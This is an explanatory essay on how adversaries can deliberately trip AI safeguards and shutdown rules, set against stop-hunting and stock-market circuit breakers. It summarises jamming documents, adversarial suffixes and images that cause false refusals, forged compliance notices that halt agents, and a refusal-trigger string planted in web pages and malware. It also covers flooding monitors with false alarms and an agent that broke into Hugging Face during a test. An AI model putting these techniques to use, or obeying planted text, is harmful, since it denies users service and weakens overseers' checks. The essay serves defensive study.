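A stop-hunter who triggers a stop-loss order can buy the shares that the order's owner has to sell. When an AI safeguard blocks a request, there is nothing to buy, so the adversary can gain only from a user not getting an answer.

A rival company might win customers whose requests keep failing, and an extortionist might demand money to stop the failures. Someone whose work an AI system checks might want to avoid the check. As with a stop-hunt, the attempt is profitable only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the attempt plus the expected penalty.

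### How an outsider can get a user blocked

Many safeguards, including Anthropic's checks on the Fable models, also read text that the user did not write. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system to summarise ten emails from the other side in a dispute. The software sends the model the emails together with the lawyer's question and some standing instructions, so if one email contains directions for making a nerve agent, a classifier may block the whole request, even though the lawyer asked for nothing dangerous.

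The lawyer can open the email and see what went wrong, so this crude version would not work for long. Researchers have therefore looked for text and images that set off a safeguard but look harmless to a person.

A refusal may come from a separate classifier with a fixed cut-off or from the model itself, which developers also train to decline dangerous requests. The model has no set threshold, so an adversary who provokes it to refuse is doing something closer to misleading a cautious employee than to setting off an alarm.

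An adversary can also overload a safeguard without making it fire. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes attacks that overload AI agents' guardrails, using up computing capacity and slowing the system down. This is a more familiar form of denial of service than attacks that depend on false positives.

### A short text that blocks almost every request

In a paper that first appeared in 2024, Zhang and colleagues looked for a short text that would make a safeguard reject any request containing it. Their main target was Llama Guard 3, a classifier anyone can download from Meta. A program started with an openly dangerous request and made it shorter and harder to recognise step by step, while checking that it still triggered the classifier.

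The tests used harmless requests that the program had not seen, including general questions, programming tasks, maths problems and logic exercises. Texts of about 30 characters, without special characters, made Llama Guard 3 block an average of 97.4% of these requests over 20 attempts.

That figure assumes the attacker has a lot of access. The attacker has the classifier's parameters, which is realistic for a public model, but must also insert the text into the victim's requests. In this study, that means changing the template that the victim's software adds to every request, perhaps by exploiting a software flaw or persuading the victim to install a corrupted template.

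The attack was weaker when the attacker could only send queries to the safeguard, or had to reuse a text built for a different one. In all of these tests, the text came at the end of the request:

| What the attacker had | Safeguard | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard's parameters | Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% |
| Queries only | Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% |
| Queries only | GPT-3.5 | 52.7% |
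| Queries only | GPT-4o | 15.5% |
| A text built for Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 2 | 65.8% |
| A text built for Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | 0.7% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons in steps. That is doubtful, since OpenAI did not train GPT-4o to reason at length before it answers. Another difference between the models is that GPT-4o itself either answers a request or declines it, while Llama Guard only sorts requests into safe and unsafe.

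Later versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger falsely. When the adversarial text appeared at a random place in the request, the first version blocked 53.5% of harmless requests and the third blocked 83.5%. Meta may have made the classifier better at spotting dangerous content without testing how easily someone could provoke a false positive.

In the other two threat models, the attacker corrupts the data that a customer uses to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose). Twenty bad examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 refuse 77.8% of harmless requests that contained a certain innocent-looking sentence. The same method made GPT-4o refuse only 12.5%. Here the attacker changes the safeguard's rule as well as triggering it, like someone who moves an investor's stop before pushing the price.

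Two existing defences against adversarial text reduced the attack's success, but with them in place the classifier caught fewer than 30% of dangerous requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack. Inspecting the template is a much better defence, because a victim who finds the inserted text can delete it.

Few people seem likely to profit from this attack. Someone who can alter files on a victim's computer can usually do something more lucrative, such as stealing data. Zhang and colleagues point out that refusals are less conspicuous than a crash, which would matter to an adversary who wanted to disrupt the victim's work for weeks without being noticed. But getting in is hard, and the victim can end the attack within minutes of finding the cause.

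### Photographs that set off a guard model

People often download pictures from the internet and upload them to AI services, so an adversary who uses images may not need to break into anything. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach the main model. They examined whether slightly altered photographs could make a guard model reject requests from the people who used them.

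The researchers used ordinary photographs of streets, rooms and everyday objects from two public collections. For each photograph, they calculated small colour changes, which they describe as imperceptible, that made the guard model process it as if it resembled a range of unsafe images. An attacker cannot know what a user will ask about a photograph, so they tested each altered photograph with ten realistic requests, such as to edit or share it. They had not used these requests when calculating the changes.

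The altered photographs set off the safeguard in 76% to 86% of these tests across four publicly downloadable guard models, compared with less than 1% for the unaltered ones. With changes half as large, the success rate was still 70% to 81%. Shi and colleagues could also choose which type of crime the model reported. They got Llama Guard 3 Vision to label harmless photographs as violent crime or sex-related crime about 80% of the time.

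These attacks also required the guard model's parameters. Photographs made for one guard model worked on another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues regard this as an advantage for a company attacking a competitor, because the photographs would disrupt the competitor's service without affecting the company's own. But the company would have to know which guard model the competitor uses, and the competitor could stop the attack by switching to another.

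Simple processing helped less. Compressing the images lowered the success rate from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them lowered it to 61%.

A rival might earn little by triggering a competitor's safeguard, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company publishes 1,000 altered photographs, and customers of a competing image editor upload them 5,000 times in total. If 80% of the uploads trigger the competitor's guard model, it blocks 4,000 requests. If one blocked request in a hundred drives away a customer worth $20, the competitor loses $800. If those customers move in equal numbers to five other services, including the company's own, the company gains $160.

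That has to cover the cost of making the photographs and justify the risk of exposure. A rival would do better if a few of the photographs became very popular, or if a customer was worth thousands of dollars. Shi and colleagues measured how often a photograph works once someone uploads it. They did not try to estimate how many people would upload one, which matters at least as much to the attacker.

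### Documents that keep a system from answering

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers a question, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the few most relevant ones along with the question. If the collection includes customer reviews or web pages, outsiders can add to it.

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that one planted document could stop an AI system that relies on retrieved documents from answering a particular question, an attack the paper calls jamming. Its examples of people who might want to do this include a business owner with bad reviews, a person with a criminal record and an employee who has attracted complaints. A refusal may raise less suspicion than a wrong answer, which might be exposed as false, because users are used to AI systems saying they cannot help.

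The experiments used 100 questions from each of two collections, one of Wikipedia pages and one of web pages. The system normally gave the model five documents. Shafran and colleagues wrote a planted document for each question and improved it by trial and error, without knowing which model the system used. They jammed 28% to 73% of the questions the system had previously answered, depending on the model and the collection. The planted documents never turned up in searches for other questions, so an attacker could suppress one answer without disrupting the rest of the system.

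Not every jammed question involved a safeguard. Some documents were designed to make the model say it lacked information, and others to make it say an answer might be harmful or misleading. Shafran and colleagues counted any failure to answer as a success, so their figures don't measure how often the model withheld an answer to avoid harm.

Besides permission to post a review, the attacker needs to query the system repeatedly and change the planted document before each query. Building a document took about 160 rounds on average, and each round tried 32 new versions, so one question required roughly 5,000 queries. An operator might notice the same question being repeated that often.

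The attacker also has to know how users will phrase the question. When Shafran and colleagues reworded it, the attack's success rate fell to between 2% and 16%. The attack would therefore work best on a site whose software always uses the same wording, such as a booking site that automatically asks an AI what guests disliked about each hotel. A hotel that expected the answer to lose it many bookings might find the effort worthwhile.

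The evidence on commercial models is limited, and the models tested are now old. Documents built for small public models jammed at most 13% of questions on larger and commercial ones, and often far fewer. Shafran and colleagues also built documents directly against three commercial models, using ten questions for each, and jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o.

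Several defences worked quite well:

- Most planted documents contained gibberish. On a standard measure of how unnatural a text looks to a language model, they averaged 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents, so a filter could easily pick them out.
- Giving one of the models ten documents instead of three cut the success rate from 72% to 26%, although another model benefited much less.
- A training method that teaches models to ignore instructions hidden in documents reduced the success rate to between 5% and 20%.

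Shafran and colleagues also report that models with better safety scores were easier to jam. A model that avoids anything doubtful may give an adversary more ways to do this. But the comparison on their main benchmark covers only three small models, and rankings from other benchmarks did not match the pattern, so the link is better treated as a plausible guess.

### False warnings that stop an agent

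The newest of these experiments used an attack that requires no gibberish and no knowledge of the model. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) studied agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools. While working on a legitimate task, the agent read a document or note to which Xiao had added an urgent, false notice that the work was on hold for compliance reasons. The official records showed no such hold.

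Xiao ran 51 tasks with each of three models and counted how often an agent that could complete the ordinary task failed when the false notice was added. Xiao also compared the usual instructions with instructions to put caution first.

| Model | Stopped by the false notice, usual instructions | Stopped by the false notice, told to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
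| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

The Gemini result is the most striking, because the cautious instructions did not affect its performance on ordinary tasks. An operator who tested only those tasks would have seen no harm from the extra caution. The GPT-5.4 result is harder to interpret, because that model also completed fewer ordinary tasks when told to be cautious. Xiao ran each task only once per condition, but the increases are too large to plausibly be due to chance.

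A better instruction was to check a warning against official records, or against the content it described, before stopping. Xiao combined this with labels showing how far the agent should trust each source. On 15 document tasks with false notices, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the cautious instructions to 100% with both changes. DeepSeek's rose from 27% to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%.

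The labels in these tests were accurate because Xiao supplied them, but a real company would have to produce its own. Forging the labels did not help the attacker much because agents still checked the official records. To stop an agent reliably, an attacker would need to change those records, which usually takes far more access than adding a note to a shared file.

Agents that learn to distrust warnings may also disregard true ones. In seven tests with documents that really were confidential, DeepSeek disclosed none under the usual instructions and one when told to verify. In a second setting, where agents prepared material for publication, disclosures rose for one model and fell for the other two. These numbers are too small to show whether verification makes disclosures more common.

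Forging a compliance notice comes closest to meeting the condition for tripping a safeguard. Writing one takes almost no effort, and a badly instructed agent will obey it most of the time. The attacker gains whatever the delay is worth to them. A supplier, for example, might want an unfavourable report to come out after a contract is signed. An employee caught forging a notice could lose their job, so the expected penalty may be the main deterrent.

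### A published string that made Claude refuse

Until 2026, an adversary who wanted to stop one of Anthropic's Claude models could find a trigger in Anthropic's own documentation. A 2025 version of *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of instructions for developers, gave a string of characters that made the model refuse when a developer used it as a prompt.

Anthropic's classifiers can interrupt Claude partway through an answer, and the developer's software then receives a refusal code but no message to show the user. The string's purpose was to let developers test how their software handled this without writing a dangerous request. But it also worked when it appeared in a web page or file that Claude was reading for someone else.

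In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik compares strings like this to a kill switch. Olejnik considers an automated system that assesses documents or source code, in which the model reads the submission before deciding which checks to run. If the submission contains the string, the model stops before choosing any, so the system runs no checks and collects no evidence. The record of the stopped run may look like that of a completed one unless the software treats a refusal as an error.

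The string stopped only the run or conversation that included it, and Claude kept working for everyone else. But it could stop the same conversation repeatedly, because chat software usually resends the earlier messages, including the string, with each new one. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused message before continuing.

Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, adds that a customer could use the string in their own sessions to disable a program that checks whether they follow the rules. The customer would lose the use of Claude for those sessions, which is a small loss if the aim is to avoid inspection.

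The string easily met the condition for anyone with such an aim. It took no effort to copy, needed no testing against the target, and worked reliably on software that did not filter it out.

### Uses of the string outside tests

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors used the string against an AI agent. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent ran on Claude and had been writing new articles, which Wikipedia's rules forbid AI to do. An editor posted the string where the agent would read it, and the agent went silent. Another editor then blocked its account. When someone posted the string again about a week later, it had no effect. An editor checked the agent's public code and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

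The agent's own account, *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), suggests that the first attempt to use the string against it worked. According to this account, the agent's scheduled sessions stopped every time they fetched its Wikipedia discussion page. The logs recorded policy violations and no errors, so the agent appeared to be misbehaving. Removing its Wikipedia task did not solve the problem, probably because the saved context still contained the string. Finding the cause took twelve hours. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* reports that the string did not work, but this probably refers to the second attempt.

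An AI system wrote that account, so the details deserve some caution, but the code change is consistent with it. To fix the problem, the operator changed the software so that it replaces the string before the model sees it.

The editors were trying to stop an agent that was breaking their rules, and they made no money from it. Site owners have had similar motives. *Blocking Claude* describes how Aphyr, frustrated with AI-generated spam, added the string to every page of a personal blog. In Aphyr's test, Anthropic's app paused the chat when Claude read a page containing the string. The benefit to Aphyr is doubtful, since spammers can still use Claude or another model to write to Aphyr even if Claude can't read the blog.

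An extortionist would have had little leverage, because a threat works only until the victim can fix the problem, and this victim could fix it permanently with a filter. A demand for payment would also have revealed that someone was causing the failures, which was the hardest part for the victim to find out.

Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and a version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* from that month omits it. Real refusals still happen. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that they arrive as successful responses, so a developer who monitors only errors will miss them. It recommends counting refusals separately and retrying the request on another Claude model. Retrying gives an adversary less reason to trip the safeguard, because the user may still get an answer.

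### Malware that tries to stop its own inspection

Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious software. Frichette cites malware that used the string, presumably to interfere with this analysis. In June 2026, other malware writers tried something similar with ordinary forbidden content.

The malware was part of a campaign called Shai-Hulud, which hides malicious code in packages that programmers download from public collections. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) reports that the June wave affected 19 Python packages. According to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud Hades Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages*, one file began with a 99-line comment requesting help with biological and nuclear weapons, followed by the malicious code. Computers ignore comments when they run a program.

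*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) presents this as an attempt to stop AI analysis. A model that reads the comment first may refuse to continue. Zscaler cites another security firm, StepSecurity, which found that the text also contained instructions for the model to report the package as clean. Provoking a refusal trips the threshold, whereas getting a false "clean" verdict means staying below it, though either result would presumably have suited the attackers.

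It is unclear whether the comment ever stopped a scanner. The security firm Socket found the packages during the same wave. Its researchers, quoted in SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*, said that conventional detection methods still work. They considered the comment a practical trick against systems that rely on a language model for the first inspection.

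A malware author can easily satisfy the condition. Adding a comment to the code takes almost no effort, and someone already spreading malware has little reason to worry about an additional penalty for it. The author doesn't need to break into anyone's system, because a scanner has to read whatever it inspects.

The benefit depends on what happens after the model refuses. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious packages, a package that gets through is worth $1,000 to its author, and the comment makes the model refuse 30% of the time. If the scanner treats a refusal as a pass, the chance of getting through rises from 10% to 37%, and the comment is worth $270 on average. If the scanner instead sends refused packages to an analyst who catches 95% of the malicious ones, the chance falls to 8.5%, and the comment costs the author $15 on average.

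Zscaler recommends that a scanner escalate any file it refuses to analyse, and never clear it. An adversary could exploit this to waste analysts' time. If each review takes 20 minutes, 300 harmless packages with the same refusal-triggering comment would take 100 hours to review. Olejnik suggests retrying a refused assessment with a filter that doesn't use a language model, which could deal with many of these packages before they reached an analyst.

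## Could an adversary force the shutdown of a whole AI system?

Shutting down a whole AI service would affect all its users at once, whereas getting one lawyer's request refused affects only that lawyer. Stock exchanges have had shutdown rules of this kind for decades, and their history suggests that such a rule can be triggered partly because people expect it to be.

### Why traders can bring on the halt they fear

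US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987 (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, 2017). Under the current rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Regulators hope a pause will give people time to think and buyers time to arrive.

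The rule first halted trading on 27 October 1997, when the thresholds were lower. A 4.54% fall in the Dow Jones index stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes prices had fallen to the next threshold, which closed the market early.

A halt also stops people from selling. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, argues that traders who fear being shut out will trade sooner than they would like, which can make prices move further. Suppose trading halts if an index falls to 95, the index is now at 95.5, and several funds have to sell shares today. Selling everything at once would lower the index by 0.6, so without a circuit breaker they would sell half now, lowering the index to 95.2, and half in the afternoon, when there are more buyers. With a circuit breaker, they might be unable to sell the second half, so they sell everything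 now. The index drops to 94.9, which triggers the halt.

Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. Traders choose to sell before the price reaches the threshold, whereas in a price cascade the selling is forced and begins once the price has reached a stop.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar result by a different route. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast dividends will grow, and the market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls below

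(1 − α)S₀

where S₀ is the starting price and α is the largest fall the rule allows. The argument runs as follows:

1. While the market is open, the price is an average of what the two groups think the shares are worth, weighted by their wealth. If optimists with 80% of the wealth value the shares at 100 and pessimists value them at 90, the price is about 98.
2. Once the market closes, nobody can sell if the news gets worse. An optimist who had bought shares with borrowed money might be unable to repay it, so optimists must get rid of their borrowed positions before the market closes.
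3. Only the pessimists can buy these shares, and they will pay no more than 90. The price at the closure therefore depends entirely on the pessimists, however little money they have.
4. The optimists can see this coming, so they start selling as the price nears the threshold. That lowers the price and makes it more volatile, which makes a halt more likely.

If the pessimists had only 10% of the wealth, the price would start at about 99 and have further to fall, so the circuit breaker raises volatility more in the model when pessimists are few. The magnet effect is negligible far from the threshold and grows as the price approaches it. The effect disappears just before the threshold, when the price would almost certainly have reached it even without the circuit breaker.

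Nobody in either model is trying to cause a halt, and the models don't show that circuit breakers are a bad idea. In the 2017 version, a tighter limit makes very large daily price ranges less likely, even though it raises volatility. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) find that circuit breakers may leave investors as a whole better or worse off, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

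### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, had fallen by 45% in three months the previous summer. A 5% move from the previous close, up or down, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day. The circuit breaker was triggered on the first trading day and again three days later. The trigger times in the table come from *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues.

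| Day | Index down 5% | Trading resumed | Index down 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 p.m. | 1:27 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. |
| 7 January | 9:42 a.m. | 9:57 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

The regulator suspended the rule on the evening of 7 January. In a statement quoted in Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, it said the rule was "not the main reason" for the slump but had accelerated it through a magnet effect. Investors also had reason to sell because the yuan had just dropped to a five-year low and a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

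Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. When trading resumed at 5% down, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, so investors who still held shares had good reason to sell at once.

Jian and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second prices of index futures, contracts that follow the index. As the index neared a threshold, the futures were no more likely to fall from one moment to the next, and ordinary volatility did not rise. But sudden jumps, especially downward ones, became significantly more likely. Traders also wanted to trade more, while the supply of standing offers did not change significantly. Jian and colleagues found no such pattern in a period before the rule existed, when the index made a move large enough to have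 triggered it.

This is reasonable evidence that the circuit breaker made the falls faster, although it comes from only two days of halts. It does not show that the circuit breaker started the falls. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) also finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility.

Past price falls are a poor guide for setting such a threshold, according to the 2017 paper by Chen and colleagues. A regulator who checks how often the index fell by 5% in earlier years could underestimate how often halts would occur, because nobody was then selling to get out before a halt.

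None of these explanations involves someone triggering the rule on purpose. Pushing an index of 300 large companies down by 5% would be enormously expensive. But if the index were already down 4.5%, an adversary might need to push it only slightly further, because selling by frightened investors could then take it to 5%.

### Who can shut down an AI system in late 2026

The best-known proposal for an AI shutdown rule is a US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

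The bill would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to be able to shut the system down, and also to cut off particular users or kinds of use. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines as any of these events outside structured testing:

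- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

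These conditions are public, and only one requires damage. The sabotage condition does not specify who must commit it, so an outsider who interfered with a shutdown instruction might create a covered incident. An outsider might also create one by planting instructions that make a company's AI agent pursue the outsider's goal.

But an incident would not trigger a shutdown automatically. The Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident had occurred. The Homeland Security Secretary "may" then order a proportionate response, which could be as narrow as suspending one account. An adversary would therefore have to mislead several officials and get them to choose a drastic remedy.

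If that worked, the effect could last for days. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The company would have to obey the order in the meantime, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

When a person decides whether to shut a system down, that person may also abuse the power. In *License to Kill*, Dawson (2026) worries that a government could use a kill switch against political opponents, or disrupt connected systems in other countries by shutting down a company at home.

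Developers also have their own emergency stops. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI now has an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

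People still make this decision, but the activity stops if they run out of time. Suppose two people are on duty and each false alarm takes one person ten minutes to clear. Together they can clear six in half an hour. If ten arrive at once, they have to pause the activity that triggered the other four, even if all ten are false. An outsider could exploit this only by making OpenAI's agents look dangerous to the monitor, and it is unclear how hard that would be.

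OpenAI says it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". That would be a kill switch that triggers automatically when a condition is met, so the choice of condition would matter a great deal.

Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether its monitors notice sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Its monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert staff. In one set of tests, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught half of them. A company would have good reason not to let such an inconsistent monitor shut down a service without human review.

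Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets a human operator stop a single request, an agent or a whole company's account. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more automatic control, in which AI chips run only while they have a valid licence. An adversary might be able to shut down a system that uses such chips by blocking the renewal of their licences, without having to trigger an alarm.

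A developer can also hold back a model before anyone depends on it. Dawson notes that OpenAI announced a delay to its Astra model on 7 August, after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI chose the delay itself, and no outsider could have been sure of causing it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a US government order, rather than an automatic rule, forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the government placed both under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

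The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. They then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and sent the export control letter late that afternoon.

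These accounts don't show that anyone set out to force a shutdown. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had something to lose from a shutdown. It told Axios that governments often seek its advice on security risks. The other companies' motives are unknown.

People disagreed about whether the report justified the order. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report, thought the government had overreacted. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had not taken the problem seriously.

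Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness. The problem would be greater if the standard were automatic, because any rival with a good security team could get a competitor's best model withdrawn by finding and reporting one weakness. In June a rival would have needed to persuade officials, who told Axios that they did not consider other companies' models as dangerous as Mythos.

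The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests in routine programming, so the report continued to affect users after the shutdown ended.

Anthropic has since proposed a public scale for judging how serious such a weakness is, based on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures immediately after confirming the severity, but it does not promise to shut the model down.

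| Shutdown or pause | What sets it off | Who or what decides | Is the threshold public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's circuit breaker, 2016 | A 5% or 7% move in the index | Automatic | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | A covered incident | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The definition is public, but the response is discretionary |
| OpenAI's pause on agents | An alarm not cleared in 30 minutes | Staff, with a pause as the default | The time limit is public |
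| Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch | An operator's command | The operator | There is no fixed threshold |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Officials' view of a security threat | The US government | There was no announced threshold |

### A rule that counts incidents

An automatic rule would be easier for an adversary to exploit. Suppose a company's AI service receives 10,000 requests an hour, and a classifier flags an average of 20 of them. If flags reach 50 in an hour, software suspends the service for everyone until staff have investigated.

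If flags occur independently, the chance of 50 or more in a given hour is about one in 80 million, so the rule should fire by accident about once in 9,000 years. But an outsider can trigger it deliberately by sending openly dangerous requests. Thirty would be enough in an average hour, and 40 would be enough more than 99% of the time. The requests might cost a dollar in total. The company relied on past traffic from people who had no reason to trip the rule, which is the mistake Chen and colleagues warn regulators about.

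Whether the attack works depends first on what the rule counts. Programmers also use the term "circuit breaker" for software that stops sending requests to another system after too many failures. WunderGraph's *Circuit breaker* documents one such product, which counts timeouts and broken connections as failures but not error messages. An outsider can therefore trip it by making the other system too slow to answer, but not by provoking thousands of error messages. In the AI example, the attack would be much harder if the rule counted only incidents in which the model actually gave a dangerous answer.

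It also matters whether 30 flags from one account count as 30 incidents or as one. If they count as one, the outsider needs 30 accounts. That would stop a casual prankster, but one reseller of access to Claude ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

The company could instead suspend the service when more than 1% of requests are flagged. At 10,000 requests an hour, the outsider would need to add 81 dangerous requests to the usual 20. At a million requests an hour, with 2,000 flags, the outsider would need to add about 8,100. This makes a large service harder to shut down, but only while it is busy. If traffic drops to 1,000 requests an hour at night, with two flags, nine more dangerous requests would be enough.

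The length of the outage depends on how the service restarts. arc42's *Circuit breaker*, a guide for software designers, describes a common method in which the software waits for a set time, then lets a few test requests through. Normal service resumes if they succeed; otherwise the wait starts again. Suppose the AI company lets through ten requests and extends the suspension if the classifier flags any of them. An outsider who keeps sending 20% of all requests has an 89% chance of getting at least one among the ten.

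Requiring a person to confirm the incidents before a shutdown would stop most of this but would delay the response to a real emergency. *(Breaking) Circuits on Ethereum*, a blog post about automatic stops for cryptocurrency software, describes a similar dilemma between waiting for a third party to decide and preventing "griefing attacks", which are meant to harm other users.

Even an easy attack may not be worth making. Suppose a rival would gain $20,000 from an outage and has a 90% chance of causing one, so the expected benefit is $18,000. If it also has a 2% chance of losing $1 million in fines and lawsuits, the expected penalty is $20,000 and the attack is unprofitable. At a 1% chance, the expected penalty falls to $10,000 and the attack is profitable. The rival probably can't repeat it many times, though, because staff would change the shutdown rule. An attacker who wants to do damage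 and is beyond the reach of the courts has less reason to hold back.

### When many services depend on one model

Now suppose 500 companies have built products on the model, and each would lose $1,000 in an hour without it. An hour's suspension would cost them $500,000 in total, but the outsider would still need only about 30 dangerous requests.

The outsider also has more ways to send the requests, because many of the 500 products will have a text box open to the public. Someone who wants to disrupt a bank's customer service could send them through a recipe app that uses the same model. The bank could lose its service even with excellent security, because incidents from the recipe app count toward the same shutdown rule. If the rule suspended only the product the incidents came from, the bank would be unaffected.

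The harm from a shutdown depends largely on whether customers can switch to something else. On 12 June, a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a short message every minute recorded that it stopped working at 9:59 p.m. Washington time (Willison, 2026). The error message recommended Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and software that could switch automatically would hardly have been interrupted. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would probably be much more disruptive.

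The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider rules that move users to a backup system or an earlier version, and to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But a backup helps only if it has spare capacity. Suppose model A handles 10,000 requests a minute when its service is suspended. Model B can take 3,000 more and model C 5,000. Together they could answer 8,000 of the 10,000 requests if A's customers divided themselves sensibly between them.

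If the customers have all chosen B as their backup, B receives far more requests than it can handle and starts to time out. Circuit breakers in the customers' software treat the timeouts as failures and switch to C, and B's original customers may switch too. C then becomes overloaded as well. The cascade ends when there is enough spare capacity to absorb the requests that each failure sends on, just as a price fall ends when there are enough buyers below the stop-loss level to absorb the selling. Rate limits partly protect B and C by letting them reject excess requests before their existing customers are affected.

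Expecting a suspension could add to the problem, because companies might rush to finish their work before losing the model, as investors rushed to trade before the halts in China. The extra requests would be ordinary, so they would not trip a rule that counts dangerous requests, but they could trip one that measures traffic or timeouts.

If software automatically resends refused requests to a second model with its own incident count, the same 30 dangerous requests could suspend both models.

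## Where does the comparison with stop-hunting fail?

When suspending one AI model overloads its backups, the result is much like a price cascade, but most safeguards have less in common with stop-loss orders. Tripping a trigger rule is worthwhile if pB > C + F, where p is the chance of success, B the benefit, C the cost and F the expected penalty. Stops and safeguards differ in all four terms.

### Whose conduct the rule measures

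Every investor with a stop at 45 depends on the same share price, so one large sale can trigger all their stops. A safeguard classifier, however, usually scores one user's request at a time. If the user typed everything the model reads, an outsider can't affect the score, and p is zero. This difference matters most because it rules out most attempts to trip someone else's safeguard.

The comparison holds again when a model reads text from other people. Anthropic's classifiers check web pages and files as well as the user's question. Frichette points out that in a chat with several members, one member can add something to the shared history that affects everyone else's requests. An agent that answers email or searches the web needs outside text to do its job, so its owner can't block that text without losing most of the benefit. Investors are in a similar position, since a stop that didn't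 depend on the market price would be useless.

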